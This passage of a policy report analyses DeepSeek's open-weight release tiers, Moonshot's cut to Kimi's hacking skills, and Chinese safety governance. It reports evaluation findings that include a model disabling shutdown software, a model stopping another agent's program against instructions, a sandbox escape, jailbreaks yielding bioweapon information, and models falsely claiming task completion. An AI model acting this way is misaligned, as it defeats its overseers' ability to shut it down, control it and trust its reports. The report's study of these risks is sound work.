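DeepSeek also described the filters around R1, which look for keywords and use a model to review risky conversations. Someone who downloads the weights does not get these filters, so the jailbreak finding was most worrying for downloaded copies.

### Private tests and the release of V3.2

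In the same month, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier risks". Chang and Hsiao, who relay the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, note that the evaluation's scope and timing were unknown. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

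They describe the tests as covering risks to "public safety and social stability". "Social stability" could include political content as well as weapons or loss of control, so it is somewhat unclear what was tested. They attribute the secrecy to Beijing's caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If that is right, DeepSeek's silence is only weak evidence that it ran no tests.

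DeepSeek released the weights of V3.2 in December 2025 without documenting any safety tests, a year after it signed the Chinese pledge to red-team its models before release. Transformer criticised the omission. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 privately, which would fit the September report of private tests, or it may have run one evaluation in 2025 and never repeated it.

DeepSeek was not very open about its training data either. In its guide to how its models work, DeepSeek promises to protect users' right to know. Yet Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosing how it acquires its data. The report quotes DeepSeek as saying that it filters public web data to enrich its models' knowledge. The London signatories wanted developers to filter data for the opposite purpose, to keep dangerous biological knowledge out.

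American government testers found security and censorship risks in DeepSeek's models, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*.

### Two outside evaluations in autumn 2026

Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The company ran 34 evaluations of whether an AI agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one involving blackmail.

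The shutdown results are the most relevant to loss of control. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. Explicitly telling it to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2%. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers think the model can still put finishing a job ahead of caution.

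A single instruction improved the results considerably, which is encouraging for developers who include it. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Fangcun took no money or free computing power from DeepSeek, so it was fairly independent, but it could test only what any customer could reach through the public service.

In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the results illustrated problems common to large models, not ones specific to DeepSeek. He also argued that outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than closed ones. *Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, so its friendly interview suggests that the authorities tolerate at least some published criticism of a leading Chinese model.

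DeepSeek itself commissioned the other evaluation. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that Concordia AI published a systemic-risk assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November. If the 0813 in the model's name stands for 13 August, the assessment came about 15 weeks later, more than twice the median delay in SemiAnalysis's count.

Still, DeepSeek had gone further than Z.ai, which had reported commissioning no outside tests of this kind before release. But Concordia AI co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines, so it is not a complete outsider.

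### What the policy requires

DeepSeek published the policy summary eight days after Concordia AI's assessment. In the summary, according to IT之家, DeepSeek says that models have become much more capable and that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced ones may already pose systemic risks. DeepSeek also wants to preserve the benefits of open weights, which it says include faster research, outside checks on how models behave, and letting users keep their data on their own computers, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

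The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses a model separately for each area. It also assesses publishing the weights separately from offering the model through its website or API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model.

The tests measure a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) and the effectiveness of its safeguards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. A model that can deceive people but rarely tries to is less dangerous than one that often tries. But good propensity results are less reassuring for open-weight models, because someone can retrain a downloaded model to behave differently.

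DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models and places it in a tier for each risk area. The conditions below combine accounts from IT之家 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
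| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of it, and committee approval |

According to 观察者网, the red-line analysis follows version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It uses five kinds of red line across the four areas and the framework's three dimensions: deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability.

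DeepSeek drew on the laboratory's framework, which in turn drew on the red lines that Yao, Zhang and Xue signed in Beijing. This is the clearest known link between DeepSeek's policy and the scientists. It does not show that any of the three advised the company, and DeepSeek does not mention them in the reasons it gives.

An AI technology ethics committee oversees the policy. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. China's 2023 measures on ethics review in science and technology also require such committees to have at least seven members, so DeepSeek may have based its committee on those rules.

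### A model that is weak in biology and strong in cyber

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is very good at hacking but knows little biology. The scores below are invented, and higher numbers mean greater capability.

| Risk area and date | Strongest open-weight model | Global frontier | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, at launch | 50 | 70 | 35 | L1 |
| Cyber, at launch | 60 | 75 | 78 | L3 |
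| Cyber, six months later | 70 | 85 | 78 | L2 |
| Cyber, a year later | 80 | 95 | 78 | L1 |

DeepSeek first tests the model without the filters and misuse detection that the company uses on its own service. IT之家 lists this test under L2, but 观察者网 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that the test applies to every model whose weights the company plans to publish.

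The biology result alone would allow publication after an ordinary assessment. But the cyber score is above the global frontier, and a single L3 area is enough to trigger the strictest rule. DeepSeek does not average the two scores, so the low biology score does not offset the high cyber score.

The next step in the red-line analysis would be to assess what someone could do with the weights. The environment is any sufficiently powerful computer, without monitoring by DeepSeek, and the threat might be a small criminal group. If the model could find and exploit weaknesses that let such a group shut down a hospital network, DeepSeek would struggle to show a sufficient safety margin.

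It could then delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability. Removal is the least certain of these, because retraining can restore knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. Switching off the filters is an easier test than the retraining that Tse and colleagues recommend, because it shows only what the model does as released and would not reveal whether such knowledge can be restored.

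DeepSeek could still offer the model through its own service, where it would keep control over access, after a separate assessment.

### Tiers that move with competitors

In the example, the model moves from L3 to L1 within a year without becoming any less dangerous. Its cyber score stays at 78, but a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 80. DeepSeek could then publish its own model's weights after an ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

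The best argument for this rule is that DeepSeek's release would by then add little danger, because a criminal who wanted a hacking model could already download a slightly better one. Keeping the weaker model private would deny it to researchers and defenders while doing little to stop attacks. The rule also spares DeepSeek the difficulty of choosing a fixed score at which a model becomes dangerous.

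But a second dangerous model can still add risk, for example if it is cheaper to run or easier to retrain. The rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If another company published a model that was past a red line, DeepSeek could put any weaker model in L1, even if that model was also past the line. The ordinary assessment might identify such a model as dangerous, but news reports do not explain what a model must do to pass.

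The red lines are less fixed than they appear because, although they come from a framework that applies to every model, DeepSeek requires the analysis only for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight one. A stronger policy would keep the relative tiers and add an absolute limit in each area that also applied to L1.

Relative tiers can also make the policy stricter. If American companies hold back their best models and DeepSeek compares its own only with released ones, the frontier it uses for comparison is lower and it reaches L3 sooner. The policy's strictness therefore depends heavily on which reference models DeepSeek chooses and how often it updates them.

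### How the policy compares with the scientists' requests

The policy goes furthest towards meeting the request that developers test their models and show that they stay within limits.

| Request to developers | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| Spend a third of AI R&D on safety | No reported budget share |
| Test models and show that they stay within set limits | Tests in four areas, with red-line analysis at L2 and L3 |
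| Monitor models or their use after release | No reported details |
| Delay release at a dangerous level of cyber capability | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Give vetted defenders early access | Staged release considered at L2, with no reported promise to defenders |
| Control who can use the most dangerous capabilities | Separate assessment for the website and API, with no reported identity checks |
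| Filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data | No reported filtering, though DeepSeek may remove a capability after testing |
| Strengthen refusals and the detection of misuse | Tests of whether safeguards work, and strict safeguards at L2 |

The cyber provision is close to what the London signatories wanted seven months earlier. It could stop a release, including one of open weights. But the signatories wanted companies and governments to set the trigger together, and DeepSeek set its own.

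The policy also falls well short of the safety case proposed in Venice. DeepSeek has no reported numerical thresholds, and it has to document a sufficient safety margin only in internal records, so outside scientists could not check whether the margin was large or whether the committee had simply declared it sufficient.

According to 程, DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate. That could improve its disclosure record, which the Future of Life Institute had graded D-. But a model card need not contain safety results, as SemiAnalysis found in its count.

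There is no reported requirement for an outside audit either. Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro shows that DeepSeek is willing to commission one, but the company can choose the evaluator and the model, or decide not to commission another. The committee can also invite outside experts but is not required to. China's 2023 measures on ethics review are stricter on this point because they call for members from outside the institution.

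The committee's independence is also doubtful. Its regular members come from within the company, including the product and operations teams, which have reasons to want a release on time. If each of the seven groups had one seat and a simple majority decided, the other six could outvote the safety team.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could probably overrule the committee. Yicai's Chinese edition reported in November that he still controlled DeepSeek after a large investment round with 31 backers. No reported provision stops him from replacing the committee's members or approving a release they have rejected, or requires the company to tell the public if he does. The same report on the policy expresses doubt that companies will strictly follow their own safety rules when the rules conflict with commercial interests.

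The policy mostly governs releases. The Shanghai framework can also require a developer to suspend development, whereas DeepSeek's reported options apply when it decides whether to release a model. The policy therefore seems to leave the company's internal use of its models largely uncovered. Yicai's Chinese edition notes that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January for safety reasons. DeepSeek is not known to have delayed either training or a release for safety.

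### The similarities with the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks, almost the same as DeepSeek's, that every signatory must assess.

| Risk | EU Code | DeepSeek's policy, as reported |
|---|---|---|
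| Weapons | Easier design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same six stages, for chemical and biological weapons only |
| Cyber | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Large-scale attacks |
| Manipulation | Persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The same two targets and methods |
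| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same three abilities lost |

The six stages appear in the same order in DeepSeek's policy and the Code. Both also use the term "systemic risk" and treat it as depending on a model's capabilities, its propensities and the resources it can use. Judging by these similarities, DeepSeek probably drew on the Code or on another document that had borrowed from it. However, TechNode and Yicai Global do not mention the Code in their reports on the policy, and DeepSeek's confirmed source for its red lines is the Shanghai framework.

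The two texts use comparisons with other models differently. Under the Code, a company may reduce its testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

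DeepSeek's L1 has no such reported condition. DeepSeek would use the strongest open-weight model as the upper limit for L1 even if that model had never had a serious safety assessment. Under the Code, it matters whether the reference model is safe, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend only on how capable it is. DeepSeek would also know little about how closed frontier models work internally, so its L3 comparisons would probably rely on published scores or on tests run through other companies' services.

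Signatories must define the Code's own risk tiers by measurable capabilities, not relative to competitors. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached and leave a safety margin. DeepSeek also uses a margin, but there is no reported measure of how large it must be.

The Code also demands more outside scrutiny. It calls for independent evaluators in many cases and for reports to the EU's AI Office, so a signatory has to explain its decision to someone other than its own committee. METR (2025) has posted a similarly structured framework with headings for external evaluators, reports on internal use and estimates of when models will reach higher tiers. DeepSeek's policy has no reported equivalent of the internal-use reports or the estimates.

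### First reactions and the missing document

The policy immediately started a debate about whether DeepSeek would stop publishing its best models. Before the release of V4, Liang had told investors that future top models would stay open and that staff used the same models as the public, according to DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir*. He called openness a long-term strategy, not a sacrifice. The policy makes that promise conditional, since it requires DeepSeek to keep an L3 model's weights private if the model fails the red-line analysis.

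Clubic's French report *Craintes sur l'IA* called this a real change because DeepSeek had previously published almost all of its large models. The Chinese technology blogger 数码风物志 was more relaxed and argued that top models could still be open if they passed stricter checks as they became more capable. He also thought such checks could protect open models in the long run, because a serious accident might lead to much tighter restrictions on all of them.

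观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer in DeepSeek's transparency centre, and described its contents from copies others had saved. It did not report why the document was gone. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text, or may have been responding to the debate or to pressure from officials.

The policy may still be in force, since DeepSeek described it as an internal framework and published only a summary. But the summary was the only official text outsiders could use to check the company's conduct. If DeepSeek has changed its mind about the L3 rule, outsiders may find out only when it publishes the weights of a model that the rule should have stopped.

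## Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent

Nearly six weeks before DeepSeek published its risk policy, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made a new model worse at hacking. It launched the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026 and gave test scores with and without the change. Alibaba and Tencent are much larger, but the available accounts of their safety work mostly describe teams, principles and an internal framework.

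### Outside tests of Kimi K3

K3.1 Pro is based on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to publish the weights for by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, run before the weights were due. K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It warned against complacency because open models with growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

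K3's lower score is not evidence that Moonshot was being careful, because it may have resulted from how the company built the model. Michael Kratsios, an American science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's output. The Decoder suggests that this may explain K3's weak cyber results.

In August, the American research company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model during a test. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier used free software from the British institute but ran the test independently. Unlike models in some other incidents that year, K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites.

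A sandbox escape mainly shows skill if the testers asked the model to look for a way out. If the model escaped while doing another task, that is closer to the loss of control that Yao fears. The sandbox may also have been badly configured. Frontier's researchers concluded only that the publicly available model lacked cyber controls.

In July, Mindgard, an AI security testing company, also found weak safeguards in two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mindgard did not establish whether the harmful information the models gave would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

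According to a BBC report relayed by the Romanian news site Digi24, Mindgard emailed Moonshot the warning on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

Moonshot told the BBC it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. In an email to Mindgard that it shared with the BBC, the company asked for more details and said its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations. That may well be true, but a model can refuse most dangerous requests and still comply when someone works hard to get around its safeguards.

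Mindgard sent its first email on the day by which Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights. Even if Moonshot had replied immediately, it might have been too late to change the downloadable model, but the company could still have improved its own service. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about weak safeguards. But answering a warning about biological weapons takes very little effort, and a company that leaves one unanswered for weeks probably has no reliable way of handling such warnings.

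### How Moonshot changed K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Moonshot relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

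The model's hacking ability rose along with its other skills. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter analysis of the launch (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security-related content in the data for mid-training, a stage before the final refinement, and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

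Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the removed material included vulnerability-research tasks, which teach a model to find weaknesses in software, and that is part of what a hacker does. Moonshot may have wanted those tasks for ordinary programming or for defence, but part of the safety measure was to stop training the model on them.

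The measure probably did not change K3's initial training, since Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base. K3.1 Pro may therefore retain whatever K3 learned about security from its original data.

The controls that Frontier found missing make a model refuse a request, while removing data makes it less able to carry the request out. Removing data is better suited to open weights, because users can retrain them. For hacking, Moonshot used the kind of data filtering that the London signatories had requested for biology. The measures reported for K3.1 Pro do not cover biology, one of the subjects of Mindgard's warning.

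### What the two scores show

K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro still did better than K3. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

The benchmark uses recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Maier explains that the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. The model must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing while the software's usual defences are on. It passes if it succeeds within three attempts.

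If the two versions were otherwise alike, the comparison is good evidence that the removed data contributed to hacking ability. The released model failed 19.0% of the tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%. It still solved about four in five, which was about a tenth fewer than the other version solved.

The number of tasks also matters, and neither Maier nor AsiaOne reports it. A benchmark of 21 tasks would produce these percentages if one version solved 19 and the other 17, and a difference of two tasks could easily be luck. A benchmark of 200 tasks would produce them if the versions solved 181 and 162, and a difference of 19 would be hard to explain by chance.

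The limit of three attempts may make the released model look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, K3.1 Pro would need five attempts to pass the rate that the other version reached in three. Extra attempts would probably help less than this, because the models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's own hacking tests tended to succeed right away or not at all.

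The benchmark also covers only part of an attack. The model starts with a hint and the source code, so the score does not measure how well it could choose a target, find a weakness without help or move through a company's network. Those skills matter most when a model carries out the whole attack itself.

The score also doesn't measure how long the reduction would last. Someone with enough computing power could download the weights and train the model on security data again. Moonshot's comparison version, which combined the same base with the kind of data the company later removed, gives a rough idea of what they might achieve.

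Once the weights are public, outsiders can test K3.1 Pro on their own collections of software vulnerabilities to see how dangerous it is. To check the effect of the data removal, they would also need access to the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot could give a trusted evaluator that access without publishing the version.

### The absolute frontier of cyber capability

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which presumably means the capability of the best model, open or closed. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is consistent with the British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap, but Moonshot used its own benchmark for the comparison.

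Moonshot reasons, as DeepSeek does with its tiers, that a weaker model adds little danger once better ones are available. It also argues that these capabilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Some evidence supports the last point. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that the AI company Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to analyse a cyberattack, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents.

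But a downloadable model can be more useful to a criminal than a closed model with the same score. If the developer of a closed model blocks someone's account, that person could run K3.1 Pro on private computers instead. For them, the relevant comparison is with the best model available for download. K3.1 Pro beat K3 at hacking, so publishing it could increase the hacking ability of open models while staying within Moonshot's stated aim.

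A stricter version of Moonshot's aim would compare each new model with the strongest open model and require more checks if the new one was better, as DeepSeek's policy does in its middle tier. Moonshot's aim has no reported capability level at which the company must act, and its limit, like DeepSeek's tiers, depends on competitors' models.

The aim also requires little sacrifice from Moonshot as long as its models are behind the frontier, though removing the data may have required more. The two published scores don't show whether the version that scored 90.5% was also behind the best closed models. If it was, Moonshot went further than its aim required, but if it was ahead of them, the release met the company's own standard only because of the removal.

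They also leave open what Moonshot originally planned to release. It may have trained the stronger version only for comparison, or intended to publish it and then changed its mind. A change of mind would be better evidence of restraint. The company gave up some ability that legitimate security teams could have used to find and repair weaknesses, but by its own account it kept the general coding skills that most customers want.

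There is less reason to see Moonshot's delay in releasing the weights as a safety measure. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, up to 11 days later. It had planned the same gap for K3. The gap gives outsiders a short time to test a model before its weights are released, as the two government institutes did in July, but it seems to be Moonshot's normal schedule. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was more cautious.

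China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology the week before the launch. The proposal may have affected how prominently Moonshot announced the data removal, but it can hardly explain the removal itself, because Moonshot must have chosen the training data earlier. The announcement may also have been aimed partly at investors. Lianhe Zaobao's *月之暗面发布K3模型首个重大升级 降低网络攻击能力* reports that Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion in its latest funding round and planned to list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

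### Alibaba's two safety teams

Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted this two-layered approach among the company's strengths. The approach makes sense for a business that also runs online shops and cloud services, because staff who already deal with fraud and intrusions can help protect its AI products.

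This division of work has a weakness when Alibaba publishes a model's weights. The Qwen team can change what a model learns and which requests it refuses, and those changes are included in the download. But a person who runs Qwen privately does not get the security team's protections on Alibaba's own servers, such as account checks or filters.

It is also unclear who would have the final say if the Qwen team wanted to release a model and the security team objected. The Institute found no clear governance structure at Alibaba and no publicly known whistleblowing channel for employees who think a release is too dangerous.

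The Institute judged Alibaba more transparent than its peers in disclosing misaligned behaviour, which means a model's tendency to deceive, cheat or do something other than what people want. The Qwen team's paper on the inevitability of reward hacking is an unusually frank example, since a commercial developer could more easily have presented such cheating as a minor fault that the next version would fix.

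An article in Mint comparing Chinese and American approaches to safety mentions controlled experiments in which some models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have completed tasks, tried to get around restrictions or behaved deceptively. Such behaviour is worth studying even without any fear of catastrophe, because a customer who gives an AI agent control of business software would want to know about it.

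This work is relevant to loss of control, but it doesn't show whether a Qwen model could help someone attack a hospital network or make a pathogen. Alibaba's failing grade for risk assessment in the Institute's index reflects that gap. Outsiders could learn more about those risks from Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of Qwen models than from Alibaba.

Mint's article, published after Mindgard made its findings public that autumn, lists Alibaba's principles as reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. None of these specifies a test result that would stop a release. Alibaba could follow them in good faith and still leave the decision about a dangerous model to whoever was in charge at the time.

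### Tencent's safety framework

Tencent has an AI safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint. Frontier safety frameworks are organised around possible harms instead.

Tencent's framework could still set limits on dangerous capabilities. For example, removing dangerous material from training data would fit under data, and tests for dangerous capabilities could come under algorithms. But a document with the same three headings could also cover only privacy, unreliable recommendations and service failures.

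Mint describes DeepSeek's guidance for AI agents in more detail. The guidance recommends limiting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for significant operations. A customer could check whether an agent product follows these recommendations, but checking whether Tencent follows its framework is much harder because only the framework's broad subjects are known.

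By treating AI safety as part of corporate security, companies like Alibaba and Tencent can reuse people and procedures that have worked for other products. Mint notes that the Chinese government imposes many of the safeguards they must apply. The approach works best for familiar problems, such as stolen data or forbidden content, and less well for dangerous abilities that nobody intended a model to acquire during training. Moonshot discovered an unintended increase in its model's hacking ability only because it measured that ability as training progressed. A security team that examines only the finished product would probably find out later.

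### Four questions and the evidence on staff

The four questions from the start give the following results for the three companies.

| Question | Moonshot | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it published a frontier safety framework? | A stated aim on cyber capability, with no reported levels or procedure | No, as of June 2026 | It has a safety framework, but it is unclear whether it sets limits on dangerous capabilities |
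| Does it run dangerous-capability tests and report them? | Yes for cyber, with two scores for K3.1 Pro | Reports on misaligned behaviour; no full set of tests by mid-September 2026 | No full set of tests by mid-September 2026 |
| Does it have named staff or a body with power over release? | Unclear | Two safety teams, but unclear who can stop a release | Unclear |
| Has it ever changed or held back a release for safety? | Changed K3.1 Pro; no confirmed delay | Not established | Not established |

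Moonshot has the strongest answer to the fourth question, but its weak answer to the third makes the change less reassuring. If the decision to remove the data depended on a few people's judgement, Moonshot could treat its next model differently.

It is unclear how many people at any of the three companies work on catastrophic risk. Z.ai gave its staff numbers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, but Alibaba did not answer the survey, and the Institute did not grade Moonshot or Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent did promise in the Chinese pledge of December 2024 to appoint a safety leader and set up specialised teams.

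Job advertisements could provide some of the missing evidence, but readers would have to read the listed duties closely because *anquan* covers so much. An advertisement for someone to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade human oversight would be much more informative than one that mentions only *anquan*, though it would still show only that the company wanted to hire such a person.

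Knowing who leads a safety team would help if the company also explained what that person could decide. A safety leader who reports to the head of a model team may struggle to delay that team's launch. Departures are harder to interpret because people leave for better pay or a new start-up as well as over safety. A leader's departure would be more worrying if the company left the post empty or gave its powers to the product team.

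Moonshot's handling of Mindgard's emails is a small indication of how it organised this work. Somebody at the company knew enough about its refusal tests to describe the results when the BBC asked. Either the emails did not reach that person in July, or nobody with the authority to reply thought they were urgent.

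## The scientists' influence on government and the rules companies must follow

The scientists have had more visible success with the Chinese state than with the companies. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Policy documents now cover AI-assisted weapons, self-replication and loss of control. But the rules a company must meet before launching a model in China mostly concern the model's answers. No known binding rule requires testing whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

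### How the scientists built CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and some of China's leading AI thinkers soon wanted one too. Singer and colleagues describe how they got it. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after comments from Max Tegmark, a US-based researcher. The next month, the Party leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Officials explained the goal in terms that included jobs, privacy and international norms, so the leaders may not have had catastrophes in mind.

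Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and several websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one finally chosen. The government avoided choosing between the groups. CnAISDA, launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It does not include commercial developers.

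The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests where they conflict with safety.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Yao contributed his scientific reputation and Xue his access to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a security studies centre at Tsinghua, contributed her diplomatic experience. The CnAISDA website does not mention her, but she presented the network in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*.

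In the article, Fu called for cooperation against catastrophic risks and defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. That position suits Chinese developers. It is quite different from the one Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took in London a year later, when they asked for special precautions for open weights.

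### What CnAISDA can require and what it has produced

CnAISDA cannot require companies to do anything. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year, has more than 100 staff and tests companies' models. CnAISDA's main job was to advise the government and represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but it was unclear which department had given it.

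Several members, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, test models, but they already did so before they joined the network. It gave them a shared name and probably more political weight, but no more power over developers.

The most substantial text from the launch is a list of six proposals for international cooperation. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, much as the Venice signatories had done five months earlier. The Chinese version is weaker, calling only for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The network's name also differs between the two languages, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese. The proposals are addressed mainly to governments and scientists, and they do not specify which tests companies should run.

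Singer and colleagues suggested the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early measure of CnAISDA's domestic influence. CnAISDA hosted the conference session that produced the revised safety pledge. Five companies that had not signed the first pledge signed the revised one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). So CnAISDA could attract companies to a voluntary pledge, but it did not obtain a binding one.

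### How far the concern reached in official texts

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held its second collective study session on AI, where Xi called for "systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Seven months earlier, Yao and Xue had signed a call for governments to create institutions for emergency preparedness. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced the leadership's thinking. The timing is consistent with this, but other advisers could have suggested the same thing.

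Xue's influence is a little easier to trace. He and two colleagues set out "agile governance" for AI, in which regulators match their tools to the type of risk. Zhang and colleagues call it the dominant framework among Chinese academics. The State Council promised "agile governance" of AI and similar technologies in a 2025 white paper, and the AI Safety Governance Framework now includes it as a principle. Xi's demand for constant human control also resembles the 2021 norms from the committee Xue chaired. But Chinese officials repeat such phrases so often that the phrases are weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Officials can also adopt agile governance as a way of regulating without sharing Xue's worries about catastrophe.

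The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They may be right, but the plan only names the area, and *anquan*, the word translated as "security", can mean many things. The passages they cite from the plan don't assign any tasks to AI developers.

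The AI Safety Governance Framework is much more specific. It was written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. The 2025 version warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that version also describes an AI system that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said that the framework's principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to protect human survival.

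The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had a similar fear when they signed the red line against self-improving AI. Yet in the first section the committee also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), so both a company that wants to release a model quickly and an official who wants to delay it could cite the framework.

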